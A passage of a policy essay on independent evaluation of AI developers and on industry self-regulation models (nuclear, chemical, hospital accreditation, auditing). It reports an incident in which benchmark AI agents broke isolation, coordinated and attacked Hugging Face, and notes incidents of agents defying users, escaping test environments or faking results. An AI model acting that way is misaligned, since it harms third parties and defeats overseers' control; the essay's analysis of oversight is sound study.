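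METR's agreement with Anthropic is the most generous of the five. It excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share such details where the stakes justify it. The six evaluators work apart from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work.

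Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. A bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. METR's freedom to publish is unusual among Anthropic's evaluators. Those in the lowest of its three tiers of access, such as SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI's agreements give it more control over the evidence. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumors, and Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. But the main reason to talk to staff is to learn facts that only they know, and OpenAI can keep the details of those facts out of the report by declining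 to confirm them.

The restriction on Transluce matters more, because Transluce will test at least one internal-only model but the public will learn only about released ones. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model that primarily drove the July hacking was an internal-only research prototype that the company never intended to release. If Transluce found warning signs in a model like that, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report, but not anyone outside OpenAI.

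METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which allows a comparison of terms for the same evaluator. At Anthropic, METR can assess the company's incidents and practices. At OpenAI, it can set its own priorities, but only within one training run, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this is less than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on the scope of a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

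Under all of the agreements, the developer keeps some control over when findings are published. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods", and OpenAI can ask evaluators to delay publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use before the company fixes it, but much less so for a finding that the company broke its own policy.

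### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics responded within a day of OpenAI's announcement. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI approves members of the evaluation teams and can refuse Apollo information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's own account of its terms supports much of this criticism.

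OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

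The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. The lack of a standard does little to explain the limited access, because Anthropic had none either and had offered METR much more access a month earlier. Still, Transluce and METR will see material that outsiders rarely see. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in a follow-up early in 2027.

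Mowshowitz noticed a more basic gap. None of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI has arranged evaluations of its models and tests, but no audit of its conduct. It presents the agreements as part of meeting its commitments under the White House accord.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The limits on access affected the best-documented outside investigation so far. In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym when AI agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

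OpenAI first planned a two-day site visit for the outside reviewers. After they raised questions about the data, it invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

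OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and a period that ended on July 13. This excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes, so the investigation could not show whether the attack was part of a pattern. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's own report either, though OpenAI had hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

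The investigators also could not run the model that had played the largest part in the incident. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts to read in so little time, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyze them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident. In one case, the analyzing agent described plainly malicious behavior without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators found no evidence that it understated this on purpose.

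OpenAI allowed the evaluators to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited them to thirty in the published report. They paraphrased some of the rest. They state at the start of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted.

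A footnote in the report is the clearest evidence that an evaluator can depend on a developer without taking a fee. Wijk and two colleagues write with unusual frankness that they knew a serious investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgment in drafting, editing and agreeing to redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions. In terms of the earlier model, the value that influenced them was future access.

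Readers who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* disagreed about its value. One said nobody should call the report independent, and wanted investigators with the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. Others were glad it existed, since the alternative was OpenAI's account alone. Both views are reasonable, because the report is good evidence about what the agents did that week but very weak evidence about how OpenAI managed the risk.

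### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees that autumn also raised the question of whether staff can safely talk to evaluators. OpenAI cites its rules on sensitive information, while two of the three say they were dismissed over their contacts with outside evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report. NPR reported that one of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators.

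No public evidence establishes why OpenAI dismissed them. All three regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that during Balesni's last week at the company, outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised much more. The three may resent OpenAI for dismissing them, but they also knew the negotiations at first hand.

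The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI's account is correct. An engineer who wants to warn an evaluator must now guess which details count as sensitive. Under Apollo's terms, if an engineer who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, it has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The engineer would then probably be unable to stay anonymous.

### What a standard could fix

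Transluce plans to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions, and will also report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. If every evaluator did this, readers could compare reports that currently rest on privately negotiated terms. A useful disclosure rule would cover:

- the models, dates and questions in scope, and who chose them
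- each request for access and the developer's answer
- how many staff the evaluators interviewed, and whether the company chose them or sat in
- the number and type of redactions, and whether any of them affected a conclusion
- how long the developer held the report before publication

These criteria are exact, and an auditor could check most of them against emails and access logs. Meeting them would also require the developer to disclose very few trade secrets.

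A standard could also define "employee-like access", a phrase that now covers very different arrangements. Anthropic's comparison with its own risk assessment teams offers a workable test. The developer would name a team, list the systems that team can use, and give a reason for each one the evaluator cannot use. The September letter on independence called for several evaluation groups to have this level of access, but Anthropic had given it to only one by October, and OpenAI to none by November.

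A neutral party who can read the redacted text should settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic lets METR object publicly, but readers cannot judge a dispute without seeing the text. At OpenAI, Transluce can appeal to executives and then to the board committee, which is independent of management but still part of OpenAI. A government testing institute would be a better choice because it already handles confidential material from developers. The standard could set a deadline for the institute's decision and a maximum delay for publication.

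METR's proposal, published the day before Anthropic's announcement, calls for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Common terms like these would help evaluators in negotiations, because at present an evaluator that insists on private interviews can lose the work to one that doesn't. If the few groups able to assess a frontier model all insisted on the same minimum terms, a developer would have to accept them, hire a less qualified evaluator or go without an evaluation.

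Refusing to work on narrower terms would sometimes be a mistake. The Hugging Face investigation fell short of METR's later proposal, but the public would know much less about the incident if the investigators had refused. A sensible standard would therefore require disclosure for every evaluation and allow work on narrower terms if the report carries a clear label such as "limited scope".

Some kinds of access have to be arranged before an incident happens. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents of AI agents defying users, escaping test environments or faking results, and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and study the training data. A standard could require developers to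 keep a secure, working copy of any model involved in a serious incident, along with its logs, so that outsiders can still test it after the company withdraws it from use.

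## Sanctions that a private body can impose

Suppose an evaluator reports that Calder released Heron without the tests its own policy requires, and Calder does nothing about it. A private body can change Calder's mind only if it has a credible sanction, which has to meet three conditions:

1. The body can impose it, in law and in practice.
2. The member cannot avoid it by leaving.
3. Using it does not ruin the body.

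The second condition puts a ceiling on any penalty. If a standard-setting body fines Calder $50 million, but membership is worth only $5 million to Calder in reputation and sales, Calder will resign instead of paying. A member therefore loses the smaller of the sanction, S, and the cost of leaving, X. If p is the chance that the body detects a breach and C is what the member saves by breaking the rule, the rule deters only when:

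p × min(S, X) > C

Suppose membership in a private standards body is worth $5 million to Calder, an AI developer that can resign rather than pay a fine. With a 50% chance of being caught, Calder expects to lose $2.5 million by skipping a required test, so it will skip any test that costs more than that. Raising the fine to $500 million would make no difference because Calder would resign, but a law requiring membership would. Expulsion by FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory organization, is a serious threat because a brokerage generally has to be a member to deal with the public.

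The third condition depends on who pays for the body. A body funded by equal dues from six members loses a sixth of its income if it expels one.

### Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission on the accident called on the industry to write and enforce its own standards, which would be higher than federal rules required. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in response.

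The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other utilities. In the early 1990s a plant could expect a visit about every 17 months, according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The teams apply objectives that go beyond the minimum set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. INPO has no legal authority over the utilities.

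The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) rates each plant and keeps the report confidential, but the utilities' chief executives meet every year and learn how their plants compare. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on interviews with more than a hundred people, credits this peer pressure with much of the improvement in nuclear safety. The title refers to the utilities' shared risk that an accident at one plant would turn the public against all of them.

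If a utility ignores inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), INPO can go to the chief executive and then to the company's board. Slides from a 2011 presentation at CSIS, a Washington policy institute, list plant shutdowns and changes of leadership among the possible results. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and it gained more authority after a review by senior executives.

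INPO's ratings also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, all reactor operators must contribute if an accident at any one of their reactors causes very large damages, so they effectively insure each other. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Every company that operates an American nuclear plant has remained a member since INPO began, according to a document published by the NRC.

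INPO criticized Philadelphia Electric, the operator of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticism to the company's directors in very harsh terms. The chairman and the president both left in 1988, and the plant restarted the following year. INPO's peer pressure helped to remove them, but only after the NRC's shutdown had stopped the plant from earning money.

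INPO has twice given its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO can't share its assessments often, because utilities would stop being candid with its inspectors if they expected it to, but the possibility strengthens every milder step it takes.

INPO therefore comes close to meeting all three conditions, though much of its power comes from insurers and the NRC. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted a similar body for offshore drilling, and its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told Claims Journal (2010) that the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

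It is harder to show how much INPO improved safety. According to the consultancy Stoneturn, no worker died from an injury at an American nuclear plant between 2003 and 2008, while 20 died at hydroelectric plants, which employed fewer people. But these figures cover workplace accidents rather than the risk of a meltdown, and they can't be used to separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

INPO's critics object mainly to its secrecy. The campaign group Nukewatch reports that industry watchdogs call it "the shadow regulator" and fear that the NRC is handing its job to INPO. GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but the NRC had cut back one kind of special inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. The NRC also decided about 12 times in two years not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately.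 GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless.

Secret ratings would be harder to defend for AI than for nuclear power. Each utility usually served its own region, so its customers could do little with a bad rating, but a hospital choosing between two AI models could use one immediately. A reasonable compromise would keep interviews and early drafts confidential, publish the ratings, and give the public supervisor everything. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors had to read the reports of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but they could not keep copies, and the agency had agreed not to base regulatory action on the reports.

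### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

American chemical companies also had a reputation problem in the 1980s. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the public blamed the whole industry. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt.

The six codes of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, contained more than 100 management practices but set no levels of pollution. A company had to reduce its waste continuously but could decide by how much. A plan to use less paper in the office could satisfy this requirement. ISO/IEC 42001 gives AI companies similar freedom.

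Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a form signed by the chief executive. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox studied the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). One of the association's board members said the approach had "no iron fist".

Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each facility's reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals by how dangerous each chemical was. They then measured how far the facility's releases were above or below the amount they predicted for its size and line of business.

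Companies that joined were larger and better known than those that did not, and they polluted more for their size and sector. A company with a poor record has more to gain from a program that makes members look alike, and King and Lenox warn that such a program can act as a "smoke screen".

Members of Responsible Care then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's total toxic releases, weighted by danger, fell by nearly 50% over the period, but the faster progress after 1990 came from non-members. Members improved no faster than they had before the program existed. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

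The evidence that members did worse is not conclusive. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed characteristics of each company. That method relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. A safer conclusion is that the program did not make members improve faster than other companies.

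Responsible Care met none of the three conditions. Antitrust law restricted the penalties that competitors could agree to impose on each other. A company that left lost its trade association membership but could still sell chemicals. And expelling a well-known member would have drawn attention to the kind of behavior that the program was supposed to make people forget.

The association later made outside checks compulsory. By 2002 it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, its spokesman said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report had credited his research with directly helping to improve the program. These checks made it much harder for a member to adopt the codes only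 on paper. They raised p, the chance of detection in the formula, but did not increase what a member would lose by leaving.

### The Joint Commission and American hospitals

A hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, must pass an inspection. State inspectors can carry it out, or the hospital can pay a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. In 2021, 82% of participating hospitals used an accreditor. The largest accreditor by far is the Joint Commission, a nonprofit.

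The Joint Commission rarely denies hospitals accreditation, although losing it can threaten their Medicare payments. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), it accredited 2,922 hospitals in the 2021 fiscal year and denied accreditation four times in 913 inspections. Another 59 hospitals withdrew voluntarily. DNV, a smaller rival, issued 13 denials in 167 inspections. Accreditors must deny a hospital that has a serious deficiency at its first inspection, but DNV made only slightly more first inspections than the Joint Commission (42 against 35), so this rule explains little of the gap. The pandemic also disrupted inspections that year.

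The Joint Commission rarely revoked accreditation in 2014, even from hospitals with dangerous violations. About 350 accredited hospitals were violating Medicare's requirements that year, and the Commission revoked accreditation for about 1% of them. More than 30 kept it although CMS judged that their violations had caused, or were likely to cause, serious injury or death. These figures come from a Wall Street Journal investigation, as reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission rarely revokes accreditation from hospitals that put patients at risk*. The Journal also found that 20 of the Commission's 32 board members were executives at health systems it accredited or at their parent organizations, according to *WSJ Casts Doubt on Value of TJC Accreditation*.

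Revoking accreditation can also be out of proportion to the violation. A town could lose its only hospital over a faulty fire door, for example. CMS has a milder option when state inspectors find a serious deficiency. It puts the hospital under state supervision until the hospital fixes the problem, and ends its participation in Medicare only if it fails to do so.

CMS also checks the accreditors, much as engineering colleges re-measured the pollution readings in Gujarat. Until the pandemic, state inspectors visited a sample of hospitals within 60 days of an accreditor's inspection, without knowing what the accreditor had found. In 2019 they made these visits to 88 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and found serious deficiencies at 43. The Joint Commission had missed at least one of these deficiencies at 37 of the 43.

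CMS warns that an accreditor with a high rate of missed problems did not necessarily do poor work. Some deficiencies may have arisen after the accreditor left, and an accreditor that found two out of three serious problems gets no credit for the two. Many of the missed problems concerned buildings and fire safety, although the Commission also missed serious health and safety deficiencies at 31% of the hospitals in the sample. These caveats explain some of the gap, but it is hard to believe they explain 37 out of 43.

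Hospitals can avoid a strict accreditor by moving to another one or to state inspection, but they can't avoid inspection altogether without giving up Medicare. The law therefore makes inspection effectively compulsory but leaves accreditors competing for clients. Licensed AI verifiers would compete in the same way in a regulatory market, so a strict verifier would also risk losing clients.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared patient outcomes at 3,337 accredited hospitals with those at 1,063 hospitals that state agencies inspected, using the records of more than 4 million Medicare patients and adjusting for differences in patients and hospitals.

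| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues were testing several outcomes at once, so they chose a strict significance threshold in advance. The difference in medical readmissions met it, as did patients' preference for state-inspected hospitals, but the difference in deaths from medical conditions did not. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better overall than those accredited by its competitors.

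The study shows that the private inspectors, who charge fees, produced results about as good as the public ones. However, state-inspected hospitals were smaller and more often rural, and statistical adjustment may not remove all the effects of that. The study does not show that inspection is useless, because every hospital in it was inspected.

In a rebuttal to the study, Pellegrini (2019) counted 170 published studies with statistical analysis and found that 79% favored accreditation or certification. Many of these studies measure whether hospitals follow recommended procedures, which accreditors check directly, and the count weights weak and strong studies equally. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 reported a benefit and five found none. Several of the 15 compared hospitals that complied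 closely with the accreditor's standards with hospitals that complied poorly. The detailed scores therefore seem to contain useful information that is lost when almost every hospital gets the same seal. An AI standard-setting body should publish grades for this reason, and because a lower grade is much easier to impose than expulsion.

CMS issued tighter rules for accreditors in June 2026 because it was concerned that some providers had kept their accreditation after Medicare terminated them for poor quality or safety (Fierce Healthcare, *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting*). CMS will watch accreditors at work, and those that fall short must submit a correction plan that the public can see. Starting in 2027, the rules will also limit the consulting that accreditors can sell to the hospitals they inspect.

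### What could punish an AI developer

A private body for frontier AI could rely on five kinds of sanction, most of which somebody else would have to carry out.

| Sanction | Who would impose it | How a developer could avoid it | Cost of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | An industry association | Carry on without membership | Lost dues, and lost influence over the developer |
| Loss of insurance | Insurers that require a clean audit | Cover its own losses | Lost premiums |
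| Loss of contracts | Large customers and governments | Sell to other customers | Customers must replace a model they rely on |
| Loss of cloud service | Companies that rent out computing power | Build data centers or switch provider | Lost revenue, lawsuits and harm to the developer's customers |
| Publicity | Evaluators and the press | Limit publication by contract | The evaluator may lose access |

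Expulsion is the weakest of these sanctions at present. No law requires a developer to join an association such as the Frontier Model Forum, so an expelled developer would lose only some goodwill and a seat at meetings. The White House accord is also voluntary.

Insurance worked for nuclear power partly because federal law requires reactor operators to carry it. AI developers have no such general duty, and the largest could pay for most losses themselves. The feature worth copying is that utilities must insure each other. Suppose six AI developers agreed to share equally the damage from any serious incident. If one developer's system caused $6 billion of damage, each of the other five would pay $1 billion, so they would all want good inspectors inside that developer. But the responsible developer would also pay only $1 billion instead of $6 billion, which would make it less careful. It would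 therefore need to pay a large first portion of the damage alone, and developers with poor ratings would need to contribute more. The safest developers would have little reason to join voluntarily, so the arrangement would probably require a law.

Large buyers of AI could act sooner by writing a safety standard into their contracts, as the card industry does with its data-security standard. A single hospital that did this would have little effect on Calder, but a government could require a clean audit from every supplier. The sanction should apply to new contracts first, because a sudden cutoff would harm customers that have built their systems on Heron. Contract requirements would not cover internal models like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

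Cloud providers could impose sanctions that affect even a developer's internal models, since the developer needs computing power to train and run them. But Google, Meta and SpaceX have their own data centers, so such sanctions would most affect developers that rent computing power, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Some providers also invest in or compete with the developers they serve, and Google does both with Anthropic. If Google cut off Anthropic over a safety finding, it would be hard to tell whether Google was protecting the public or its own sales. A provider could more reasonably agree in its contract to withhold additional training capacity until an independent body confirms that the developer has fixed a serious problem.

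Publicity comes closest to passing all three tests. An evaluator with the right to publish can use it without anyone's permission, the developer can't escape it by withdrawing from the scheme, and an accurate report strengthens the evaluator's reputation. But publicity works only if someone else reacts, which can take years. The Wall Street Journal published its findings on hospitals in 2017, and CMS's tighter rules came nine years later.

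### Six developers and the threat of expulsion

Supporters of self-regulation can argue that peer pressure suits frontier AI because there are few developers. Six chief executives can meet in one room, no company can go unnoticed, and the largest companies have the most to lose if the public turns against AI. King and Lenox list the small number of companies among the reasons INPO may have succeeded where Responsible Care did not.

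One argument against expulsion is that it would weaken a small association. If an association of six developers expelled one, it would no longer represent the industry, and it would have less information about the expelled company, possibly one of the riskiest. Governments and customers might also object if expulsion threatened to put a major developer out of business. After the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms were left to audit big American companies, which gave regulators a reason to avoid putting another out of business.

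The record suggests that both arguments give too much weight to the number of members, and that what happens to a company after it leaves matters more. The chemical association had about 180 members and still never expelled one. INPO had far fewer and never needed to expel any, because no utility could have managed outside it.

AI developers also compete for customers, while utilities in the 1980s mostly did not. The utilities could therefore share lessons and criticize each other without losing business. If Calder has a safety scandal, its rivals may gain its customers, and members may suspect that any criticism from another member is a sales tactic. Developers all fear a disaster that would bring harsh regulation for everyone, which gives them a reason to press each other on safety, but a weaker one than a bill for $1 billion. So six developers would probably put less pressure on each other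 than the utilities did, even though there are fewer developers.

A private body could still manage without expelling members if it had a series of smaller steps: a private warning, a letter to the developer's board, a lower published grade, and finally a report to a public authority with the power to act. This report should be automatic, for example when a developer has left a serious problem unfixed for 90 days. Staff would then not have to decide each time whether to offend a sixth of the body's members, and the members would have accepted the rule before knowing who would break it.

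The United States has no equivalent of the NRC to receive such a report about a frontier model. The commerce secretary has shown that export controls can take a model off the market, but the secretary does not have to act on a private body's findings.

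## Public supervision: how American auditors lost self-regulation

Like nuclear utilities, American auditors had a federal regulator, the SEC. But from 1977 to 2002 the SEC left most of the daily supervision to the accounting profession, which wrote its own auditing standards, reviewed its own firms and paid for its own overseer. Those 25 years are a long test of whether private auditors can police themselves.

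### How auditors reviewed each other

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's membership body, had a 15-member board that wrote the auditing standards. Thirteen of the board's members in 2001 came from accounting firms. The SEC accepted the board's standards for audits of listed companies, just as it accepted FASB's accounting rules, according to GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002).

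In the mid-1970s American companies were caught bribing foreign officials, several large ones went bankrupt, and Congress held hearings on whether auditors needed more regulation. The AICPA responded in 1977 by creating a section for firms that audited listed companies, requiring the firms in it to review each other, and setting up the Public Oversight Board to oversee the section.

By 2001 the section had about 1,200 member firms, which audited some 17,000 companies. Every three years each member hired another accounting firm to examine its quality controls and a sample of its audits. The largest firms reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 2001, for example, and KPMG reviewed Ernst & Young.

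Peer review did find faults, mostly in smaller firms. Between 1978 and mid-2001, the committee in charge ordered extra oversight of firms' internal monitoring 476 times and made firms hire an outside consultant 137 times. In December 2001 the section voted to expel Harold Y. Spector, CPA, a firm that had not made the changes it promised. The accounting researchers Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox later found that firms gained clients after clean reviews and lost them after bad ones, which suggests that the reports contained some useful information.

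Discipline was much weaker. The AICPA's ethics division could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents. It usually waited two or three years for lawsuits to finish before investigating, and the investigation then took about 18 months. Its heaviest penalty was loss of membership, since only the states could take away an accountant's license. A separate committee examined whether lawsuits pointed to wider problems in a firm, but it did not meet the auditors involved and only occasionally read their working papers.

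In 2000 an expert panel recommended that peer reviewers treat the Public Oversight Board, not the reviewed firm, as their main client, but the AICPA refused.

### An overseer that the firms could starve

The Public Oversight Board had five members, most of them from outside the profession, and its staff looked at every peer review. The board could attend meetings, question reviewers and publish its opinions, but it could not punish the firms it oversaw, and their dues funded it.

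The weakness in the board's funding became obvious in 2000. That January the SEC announced that PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 breaches of independence rules inside the firm. The board had already agreed, at the SEC's request, to check whether the large firms followed these rules. In May the AICPA's section refused to pay for the checks, and they stopped. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, said this raised "serious questions as to the profession's commitment to self-regulation", as quoted in the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002).

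The SEC and the five largest firms then agreed on more limited reviews. In July 2001 the board asked the firms for documents, which it still had not received by mid-January 2002. The board had also negotiated for more than a year over a new charter, which capped its budget at $5.2 million. The SEC's chief accountant at the time told GAO that Levitt had accepted this limit on the board's spending to get the firms to sign.

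On January 17, 2002, Levitt's successor, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a new private regulator, which the SEC had discussed with the profession but not with the board. Three days later the board voted to dissolve itself. Its chairman, Charles Bowsher, wrote to Pitt that its members felt they had "no other recourse" (Bowsher (2002)). In its final report the board compared its decision to that of an auditor who resigns from a client because they can no longer do the job.

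Bowsher had been a partner at Arthur Andersen in the 1970s, and another recent member had been a partner at Price Waterhouse, but both later asked Congress for a regulator completely independent of the profession. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would face the same difficulty if its members could withhold money for an investigation they opposed.

### Arthur Andersen's last peer review

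Enron, a Houston energy trader, announced in November 2001 that it would restate its accounts for the previous four years, and it filed for bankruptcy in December. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had charged it about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services.

When Enron made its announcement, Deloitte was less than a week from the closing meeting of its peer review of Andersen. Deloitte extended the review to examine a sample of audits from Andersen's Houston office, which it had not selected before, and to check Andersen's guidance on the kinds of transactions behind the restatement. These included special purpose entities, the separate companies that Enron used to keep debt off its books.

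Deloitte's peer review of Andersen did not cover the Enron audits. Peer review rules normally excluded any audit that was the subject of a lawsuit, so reviewers skipped the audits most likely to be bad.

Deloitte's review covered 240 audits and found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review*. It criticized how Andersen documented some procedures, how it communicated with audit committees and the letters it obtained from clients' managers (Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002)). Staff of the Public Oversight Board spent about 700 hours overseeing the review and agreed with the clean report. Deloitte's previous review, in 1998, reported no problems, but in June 2001 Andersen paid the SEC a $7 million penalty over its audits of Waste Management in the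 1990s.

There is no evidence that Deloitte hid anything. A clean peer review meant that the firm had a reasonable system for doing audits, not that each audit was sound, and most of Andersen's audits may have been fine. The case against peer review is that the reviewers had been alarmed, had extra time and had an overseer beside them, yet the review still did not cover the audits that everyone was worried about.

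After Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents, a jury convicted the firm of obstruction of justice on June 15, 2002 (Congressional Research Service, *Auditing and Its Regulators*, 2002). The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, shortly after the telephone company WorldCom admitted an even larger accounting fraud. The Act created the PCAOB and changed nearly every part of the old system.

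| Task | Before 2002 | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Writing auditing standards | An AICPA board drawn mainly from accounting firms | The PCAOB, with the SEC's approval |
| Choosing the overseers | The Public Oversight Board chose its own members | The SEC appoints five members, of whom only two may be accountants |
| Paying for oversight | Dues from accounting firms | A levy on listed companies, with a budget that the SEC approves each year |
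| Examining firms | Another firm, every three years | PCAOB employees, every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients and at least every three years for the rest |
| Discipline | Loss of membership | Fines, and suspension or a ban from auditing listed companies |
| Selling consulting to audit clients | Allowed, with some SEC limits | Banned for eight kinds of work, including bookkeeping and designing financial systems |
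| Hiring the auditor | Often the company's managers in practice | A committee of independent directors |

The PCAOB's authority rests on registration. A firm must register before it can audit a listed company, and a registered firm must supply documents and testimony or face sanctions. A firm could resign from the AICPA and keep auditing listed companies, but if it gives up its PCAOB registration to escape a fine, it can no longer audit them.

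The limits on consulting reduce what an auditor stands to lose by annoying a client. But an auditor can still sell tax advice to a company it audits if the committee of independent directors agrees, and it can sell any service to companies it does not audit. The company also still pays for its audit. The act moved the choice of auditor from the finance chief, whose work the auditor checks, to the committee. Under a similar rule for AI, Calder's independent directors would hire the evaluator of Heron. That would be better than letting the product team choose, but the choice would still be made inside Calder.

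Congress also allowed much of this supervision to stay secret. The PCAOB publishes a report on each firm it inspects but does not name the companies whose audits it examined. Criticism of a firm's quality controls stays confidential unless the firm fails to fix the problem within a year. The public first saw such criticism of one of the "Big Four" (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers) in October 2011, when the PCAOB released findings about Deloitte from a 2007 inspection (Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB faults Deloitte on audits* (2011)). The threat of publicity gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly, but confidentiality meant that investors relied on Deloitte for four years without knowing about the findings.

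### What stayed private

FASB continued to set accounting standards. The Public Oversight Board had wanted to put FASB under the new regulator, but Congress instead let the SEC recognize a private body as the standard-setter and funded that body through a levy on listed companies. FASB therefore no longer needs donations from accounting firms and the companies that apply its rules.

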